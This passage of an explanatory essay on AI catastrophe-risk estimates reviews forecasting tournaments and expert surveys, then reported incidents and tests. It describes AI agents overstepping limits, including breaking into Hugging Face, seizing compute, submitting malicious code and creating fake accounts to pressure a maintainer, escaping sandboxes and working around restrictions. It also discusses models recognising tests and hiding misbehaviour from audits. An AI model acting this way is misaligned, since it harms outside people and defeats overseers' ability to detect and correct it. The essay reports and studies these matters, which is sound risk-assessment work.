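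A funder deciding how much to spend on protection therefore needs the mean, not 1.6%. Bates replies that people shouldn't rely on any single average. The average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but nobody would buy trousers with 1.97 legs. Bates wants funders to find out whether the risk is high or low and to prepare a separate strategy for each case. Bates also doesn't dismiss a risk of 1.6%, since it would make a person think hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger.

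This is good advice if funders can learn which case they are in before they act. If the 16 ministers could discover how many of their barriers were weak, only the five with three or four weak barriers would buy the safeguard. They would spend £10 billion to save about £41 billion, for a net gain of about £31 billion, compared with £18 billion if all 16 bought it. But a minister who must decide without that information still needs the mean.

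Mixing different people's answers also removes any connection between answers to different steps. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a misaligned system to be hard to contain, and both could be true for the same reason. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, somewhat more than the product of the steps. The difference might reflect connections they had in mind, or the difficulty of multiplying six probabilities by intuition.

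### Barriers and dangers missing from the list

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no opinion about the four barriers should put the risk above 6.25%. One of the best ways to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems aligned with human goals, which aren't available if alignment has failed. Grossi divides the 50% chance of successful oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, oversight therefore has only a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. Including a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI, raises the estimate to 10.4%.

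Grossi is probably right that the estimate should rise, but the size of the increase depends on how many kinds of oversight he distinguishes. His numbers also conflict with his assumption that alignment guarantees successful oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance, oversight by aligned AI must have a 50% chance too, but he gives it only half of a 50% total, or 25%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula already uses the chance that oversight works *after* alignment has failed, so a forecaster who accepts Grossi's point can enter a lower number for that chance.

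He also identifies two kinds of uncertainty that such models leave out. "Option uncertainty" concerns the unknown consequences of a choice. Suppose an accident frightens governments into attempting a ban and funding for AI research disappears, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway. People would then have to oversee it with outdated methods. The attempted ban would have weakened a later barrier, but the formula records only that the ban failed. A government considering a ban needs to distinguish between trying one that fails and not trying one. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues likewise suggest estimating the risk separately for each safety strategy.

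"State-space uncertainty" is the possibility that the list of barriers is incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a barrier for "other survival stories", but Grossi objects that nobody can estimate its strength. If it has a 50% chance of holding, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it is actually four separate barriers, each with a 50% chance of holding, the risk falls to 0.39%. Giving 50% to whatever is unknown can therefore produce estimates from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending on how someone draws up the list.

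In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary in the journal that published the original paper, Dung draws a more definite conclusion from the missing barriers. He argues that leaving out a way to survive makes the estimate too high, so the method gives an upper bound. His example is a world with many misaligned superhuman systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Models like Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of the steps towards a particular catastrophe, give a lower bound because they miss other routes to disaster. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

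Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth barrier, but they doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare their estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by considering whether illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter might stop them. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but probably won't. This comparison is somewhat too favourable to their list, because we know from long experience why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a society survive superintelligence.

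Dung's bounds also account only for omissions. The strong optimist's 0.01% is an upper bound in Dung's sense, but it could be much too low if the barriers are weaker than the optimist thinks or share a flaw.

The upper bound also fails if humanity can perish while a barrier holds. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* raises this possibility for dangers that build up gradually. Banks can become more fragile for years before a financial crisis, even if no single bank could bring down the economy. Similarly, widespread use of fairly weak AI could make societies so fragile that an ordinary shock destroys them, even if a technical limit prevents anyone from building a superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI capable of causing extinction over centuries would count as powerful under their definition, so the technical limit would have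 failed. That keeps the formula valid, but the technical limit must then rule out weaker AI too, so forecasters should give it a lower chance of holding.

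## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels have found

Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of several barriers failing needs an estimate of each one. AI researchers and people with good forecasting records are the obvious sources, and the Forecasting Research Institute has been asking both groups since 2022. But good forecasters mostly earn their records on political and economic questions that are settled within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

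### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, other global dangers or existential risk in general. (A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Since it also has 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI, the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

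*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then debated them in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. For dates after 2030, they scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts (reciprocal scoring).

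The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The relative gap was larger for extinction by 2030, where the experts' median of 0.02% was 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%, compared with about eight times for extinction by 2100.

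We shouldn't read much into the exact size of the smallest figures. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction by six orders of magnitude, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect surprised the staff, but thought tournament participants were probably less susceptible. Even if they were far less susceptible, an estimate of 0.0001% may mean little more than "practically impossible".

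Superforecasters treated AI as a priority despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did this even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought. Some participants gave more mundane explanations, commenting that the written discussions were slow and that other people's hasty notes took a lot of effort to read. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

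Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth by this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though only five experts were in that group. This doesn't show that better forecasters are less worried, because predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

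### Two months of argument

Some readers blamed the stalemate on shallow discussion, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. Lohn reinterpreted the two groups' estimates of 0.1% and 25% as Belief and Plausibility.

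Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

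The study considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups misunderstood each other, but each could summarise the other's best arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says he has seen no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought their views together.

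The second was that they expected different things to happen soon. To test this, participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events before 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. For someone with exactly those figures, the possibility of such a finding accounts for only 0.01 percentage points of the original 0.1%, so the estimate would fall only to about 0.09% if 2030 arrived without one. The concerned group's median would be 25% after such a finding and about 23% without it. For a typical pair of opponents, learning whether it had happened would on average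 narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster had raised their estimate of extinction by AI to at least 5%, and for the concerned group it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved theirs. This is reasonable if those people would only change their minds in response to good evidence, but it also means the 11 opinions in each group are probably far from independent.

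The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations of the long run, was more successful. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking (the median probabilities were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar probabilities, 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is about timing. This matters for policy because four more centuries would give people many more chances to learn from mistakes.

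Finally, the groups differed in their general outlook on the world. Sceptics were wary of theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that their views on AI did not come only from what they knew about AI.

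### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue.

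Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On average, experts had given a probability of 24.6% to the actual results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Experts had put the probability of this at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%.

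Both groups made the opposite mistake with green technology, expecting more progress than occurred, and the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from their technology, and the AI experts happened to work on one that advanced quickly.

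The AI results also favour the experts less than they may seem to. All four outcomes depended largely on how quickly language models would improve so, as with copies of SketchyBot, they are closer to one trial than to four. The experts' probabilities for the outcomes were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times those of the superforecasters, so a single surprise favours the experts' picture of AI by only two to four times. Multiplying the ratios would raise that to about 65 to 1, but this would be justified only if the outcomes were independent.

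Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. A minister who consulted only the most accurate participants would therefore have no particular reason to expect a higher or lower p(doom). (Ordinary scores would not have detected inflated estimates of rare events anyway, as the comparison of forecasters F and G showed.)

Underestimating AI progress somewhat affects the superforecasters' estimates of extinction, because faster progress could bring the danger sooner. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The conditional question covered extinction from any cause,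 so the figures aren't exactly comparable.) Superforecasters had given such an early arrival only a 13% chance, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

If recent progress convinced a superforecaster that general AI would arrive by 2070, they should therefore roughly quadruple their estimate. The experts' estimate would still be six times as high, because the groups also disagree about what such an AI would do, a disagreement that none of the 38 questions tested.

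More recent forecasts have followed the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its AI had found. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027.

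Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic growth by now. So they underestimated AI's abilities but not its economic effects. An estimate of extinction risk depends on both AI's abilities and their effects on the world, and the recent record gives some reason to trust only the forecasts of effects. That record covers only a short period and AI systems that people could still switch off.

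### The estimates in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 people from industry, universities and policy organisations. The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how likely AI is to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 5%.

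The panel also gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate for 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These figures are more useful than a single p(doom), because readers can replace the experts' views on the speed of progress with their own. But they do not show the effect of any particular law.

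The panel's estimates were much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. California's SB 53 uses about the same number of deaths as its threshold for a catastrophic risk. So an event that counts as catastrophic under that law could be more likely than not, even though the catastrophe in the panel's main question is improbable.

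In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question was not restricted to AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not count a future as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

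The organisers had invited people who work on these dangers, most of whom presumably chose that work because they were worried. Inviting people who don't work on them creates a different problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it, and a survey like this can't easily show which.

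In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says that each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and that the forecasts are updated weekly. At launch, the published figure was the median of four models, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. The median probability of AI causing a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

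*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in July one model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously. But as with human forecasters, a good record may not carry over to unprecedented events. The models can also read people's earlier predictions, so their estimates are not independent evidence. Their four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, but models that have learned from much the same writing could agree and still be wrong.

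| Who and when | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Sceptics, May 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | – | – | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, May 2023 | The same | – | – | 20% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
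| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | The same, if AI is the direct cause | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | – | – | 25% |

The table can't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because the panel has different members and was asked a slightly different question. People also confuse the definitions when they repeat these numbers. For example, the institute's own launch post for the AI forecasts describes Dario Amodei's 25% as an estimate of human extinction, although he gave it for things going "really, really badly".

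### Why averaging doesn't settle it

Different definitions can't explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%, since both groups in the 2023 study were answering the same question. Nor is chance a good explanation. People who know that a coin is fair all give heads 50%, however unpredictable the toss. If informed people understood how AI would develop and only the outcome were random, we would expect their estimates to be close together. A gap this wide suggests that they believe different theories about AI and that the evidence so far is too weak to decide between them. (Each person's own estimate may still include some chance, which the gap can't reveal.)

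A natural response is to average the estimates. In the accuracy study, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's separate mistakes partly cancelled out. But mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel. If each of *n* forecasters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

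If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 22 forecasts removes 48% of the error variance, and averaging a million removes only 50%. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so their errors on that subject were at least partly shared.

The average also depends on whether it is a mean or a median, and on who took part. At the end of the 2023 study, the mean of all 22 estimates was about 12%. The median was 2.2%, halfway between the most worried sceptic, at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%. If the organisers had recruited three similar sceptics for every concerned participant, the mean would have been about 6%.

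Someone who trusts both groups equally can reasonably use 12% for a decision today. But that figure averages an estimate of about 0.5% with one of about 24%, and strong evidence for either would change it greatly. A government that could wait for such evidence before deciding might gain a lot. However, the participants expected to learn very little by 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

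## What tests and incidents can show about loss of control

Since the 2023 study, testers have measured how often AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools such as a web browser) overstep the limits people set for them. Some agents have broken into the computers of real companies. Besides deception and misspecified goals, researchers have now seen agents take resources without permission. These results support the early steps of the argument for loss of control, but the later step, to a system that nobody can stop, is still an inference.

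### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

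The same month, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that they compromised its systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in the article, calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

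*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes smaller incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

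The Hugging Face incident fits the instrumental convergence thesis well. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but they took extra computers and other people's data because both helped them do it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

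Those differences are large. People regained control once they noticed what the agents were doing, so the incident is much closer to what Stix and colleagues call a "deviation" than to a permanent loss of control. The agents were also poor at hiding their behavior. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. This is reassuring about existing systems, but less so about the systems that the argument for catastrophe concerns, which are better at hiding.

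### Measured rates and unmeasured steps

In November 2026 Anthropic published figures for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often the models used files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

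We can treat a rate like this as chance, at least for tasks that resemble the test. A company that gave Mythos 5.2 fifty such tasks in an equally weak sandbox should expect one or two violations, with a 79% chance of at least one if the tasks are independent. More runs make the estimate of the rate more precise. AISI's nine runs out of 43 are 21%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. With 4,300 runs, AISI could have measured the rate to within about one percentage point.

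Even a precise rate applies only to the conditions that produced it. After four earlier incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during hacking tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is about one in two million, while AISI saw misbehaviour in one run in five. The figures are compatible because AISI's runs all set a hard hacking challenge with the internet open, where this behaviour is likely. Anthropic's review could also have missed some cases, because Claude may share blind spots with the model whose transcripts it was checking.

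Sandbox runs, however many there are, can't show how often a violation would lead to catastrophe, because no violation has led to one. We are ignorant of that probability, and a lower rate of violations doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose that in 100 scenarios a model takes 38 careless shortcuts and makes one well-concealed attempt to escape. If training removes 36 of the shortcuts, the measured rate falls from 39% to 3%, but escape attempts are as common as before. There is no evidence that this happened with Mythos 5.2, but we can't rule it out from the two percentages alone.

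### What a clean record is worth

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the test would have caught models that do attempt sabotage.

Suppose a developer has a 5% credence that a system is dangerous, and runs a trial that never raises a false alarm. Imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 50 are dangerous. A trial that exposes 90% of dangerous systems catches 45, so 5 of the 955 systems that pass are dangerous, or 0.5%. A trial that exposes only 20% catches 10 and leaves 40 among 990, or 4.0%. In general, if the prior credence is d and the trial exposes a share q of dangerous systems, the credence after a clean result is

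d(1 − q) / (1 − dq).

Repeating a test that catches only 20% of dangerous systems will catch more of them if each system has an independent 20% chance of failing each time. But perhaps one dangerous system in five is clumsy and always fails, while the other four always pass. Repeating the test would then catch no more of them.

| What the trial exposes | Risk after 1 clean trial | After 10 | After 100 |
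|---|---|---|---|
| Each dangerous system, with a 90% chance every time | 0.5% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| Each dangerous system, with a 20% chance every time | 4.0% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| The same 20% of dangerous systems every time | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The developer usually doesn't know which row applies. If they think the second and third rows are equally likely, even a million clean trials leave the risk at about 2%. They would learn more from a different kind of trial, one that could catch the other four systems, than from all those repetitions.

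Testing for misalignment is hard because, as UK AISI explains, the tests have to determine what a model *will* do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. A tester who wants to know what a model *can* do may only have to see it succeed once. A summary of a model's alignment can also leave out a lot, as Mythos 5 shows. In June 2026 Anthropic judged the model's behaviour better aligned than that of other developers' models and of most earlier Claude models, while noting that it sometimes acted recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals. A month later it attacked outsiders in AISI's exercise.

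### When a model suspects a test

A dangerous system might pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In UK AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior as a result. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a significant choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

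A clean test record could be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models behave well when they suspect a test. Suppose that dangerous systems suspect a test 96% of the time, and then behave perfectly. The trial that would otherwise expose 90% of them now exposes only 3.6% (0.9 × 4%), and one clean result lowers the estimated probability that a system is dangerous only from 5% to 4.8%.

Whether more runs would help depends on when the system stops suspecting that it is being tested. If its suspicion lapses at random, 100 clean runs bring the estimate down to about 0.1%. But if it lapses only in scenarios where the system has nothing to gain from misbehaving, the developer learns almost nothing from further runs. The evidence somewhat favours the second possibility. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points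 out that for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspicion rose sharply in tests of shutdown resistance and in tasks with a lot of autonomy. Redwood Research concludes more generally that if models often notice audits and can strategically hide their goals, we shouldn't expect audits to catch even a thoroughly misaligned model. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe.

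Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank models even though they gave the wrong rates.

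In AISI's hacking exercise, the danger came from the model's suspicion that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A tester who excuses bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real would also have excused the attack on the software maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

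A model's awareness that it is being tested adds an error of unknown size and direction to the results. Developers can reduce this error by making tests more realistic and comparing the results with behavior in real use, but not by repeating the same test.

### A low estimate held with low confidence

AI companies have to turn this mixture of evidence into an overall judgment. In October 2025 Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). In August 2026 it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", partly because of how its models had behaved in tests, according to ITmedia (*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*).

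Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. The report supports this with four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained these particular models each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

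As with the collider's safety arguments, how far the four lower the estimate depends on whether they are independent. If they are, and each would miss a dangerous model one time in three, together they would miss one in 81, which would lower a 5% prior to about 0.06%. But if a model that hides its goals well enough to get past one would get past all four, the estimate falls only to 1.7%. Anthropic lists unnoticed test awareness among the limitations of its argument, and that flaw could weaken several of the four at once.

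METR reviewed the company's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the catastrophic risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

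The two verdicts are consistent because the first is about likelihood and the second is about the quality of the evidence. The IPCC uses separate scales for the same reason. The risk sounds settled if only the first verdict is reported, and high if only the second is.

METR's estimate was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because their training or the company's safeguards would prevent one. That reason matters more than either label. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned and a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.1%. If a more capable successor raises the second figure to 50%, the risk rises to 5%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model's goals. An estimate based on the models' limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain, and Anthropic's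 report warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but this doesn't establish what the results mean.

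### Theories that predict the same past

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that more data may never settle the question. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific approaches give about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because observations lead everyone to the same estimate. People judging the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe start from different theories, and the evidence doesn't make their estimates converge, so that probability isn't canonical.

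The argument uses Bayes' rule in the form

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if theory 1 is true) / P(evidence if theory 2 is true).

Suppose one theory predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone and another predicts that it will be safe. Both also predict that nothing terrible will happen before anyone builds it. Each uneventful year before then is equally probable under both theories, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds between the theories don't change. The essay calls this evidential screening.

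The odds people reach therefore depend on the odds they start with, and the essay questions whether reason alone can settle those. A common rule gives simpler theories a higher starting probability, but a theory that is simple in one set of concepts may be cumbersome in another, much as a short program in one computer language can be long in another. Catastrophe may seem the simple prediction to someone who thinks in terms of goals and optimisation, and contrived to someone who thinks in terms of institutions adapting to technology. Averaging over many theories doesn't solve the problem if a change of concepts raises or lowers the probability of a whole group of them together. The essay does limit the disagreement, by an amount that depends on how hard it is to translate one set of concepts into the other, so it doesn't conclude that all estimates are equally good.

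The mathematical result holds only if the two theories give the evidence nearly the same probability, an assumption the essay illustrates for AI but doesn't establish. Only some of people's starting opinions could survive a thousand years of safe AI, though the essay makes the claim without this limit. If capable AI carried a constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of a thousand safe years would be about 0.004%, so anyone who believed in that constant risk would have to abandon the belief after a thousand safe years. As with SketchyBot, the opinions that survive are those in which the danger begins only after something changes, such as the arrival of superintelligence.

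The essay is closer to the truth over the periods people argue about. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories, one on which the risk of extinction this decade is 10% and one on which it is zero. If the decade passes without extinction, their credence in the first theory falls only from 50% to 47%.

The essay's second argument concerns the definition of existential catastrophe, which many people take to be a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, since people might still recover later, so anyone who simulates the future has to choose an arbitrary stopping point. This is a fair objection to estimates of permanent disempowerment. It doesn't apply to Hubinger's estimate, because whether all humans are dead within ten years has a definite answer.

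### Agreeing beforehand what a warning means

Striking events can also fail to bring people's estimates closer together, because people may interpret them in opposite ways. The essay describes a hypothetical new model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One camp raises its estimate of the risk because it concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the shock to make governments act in time.

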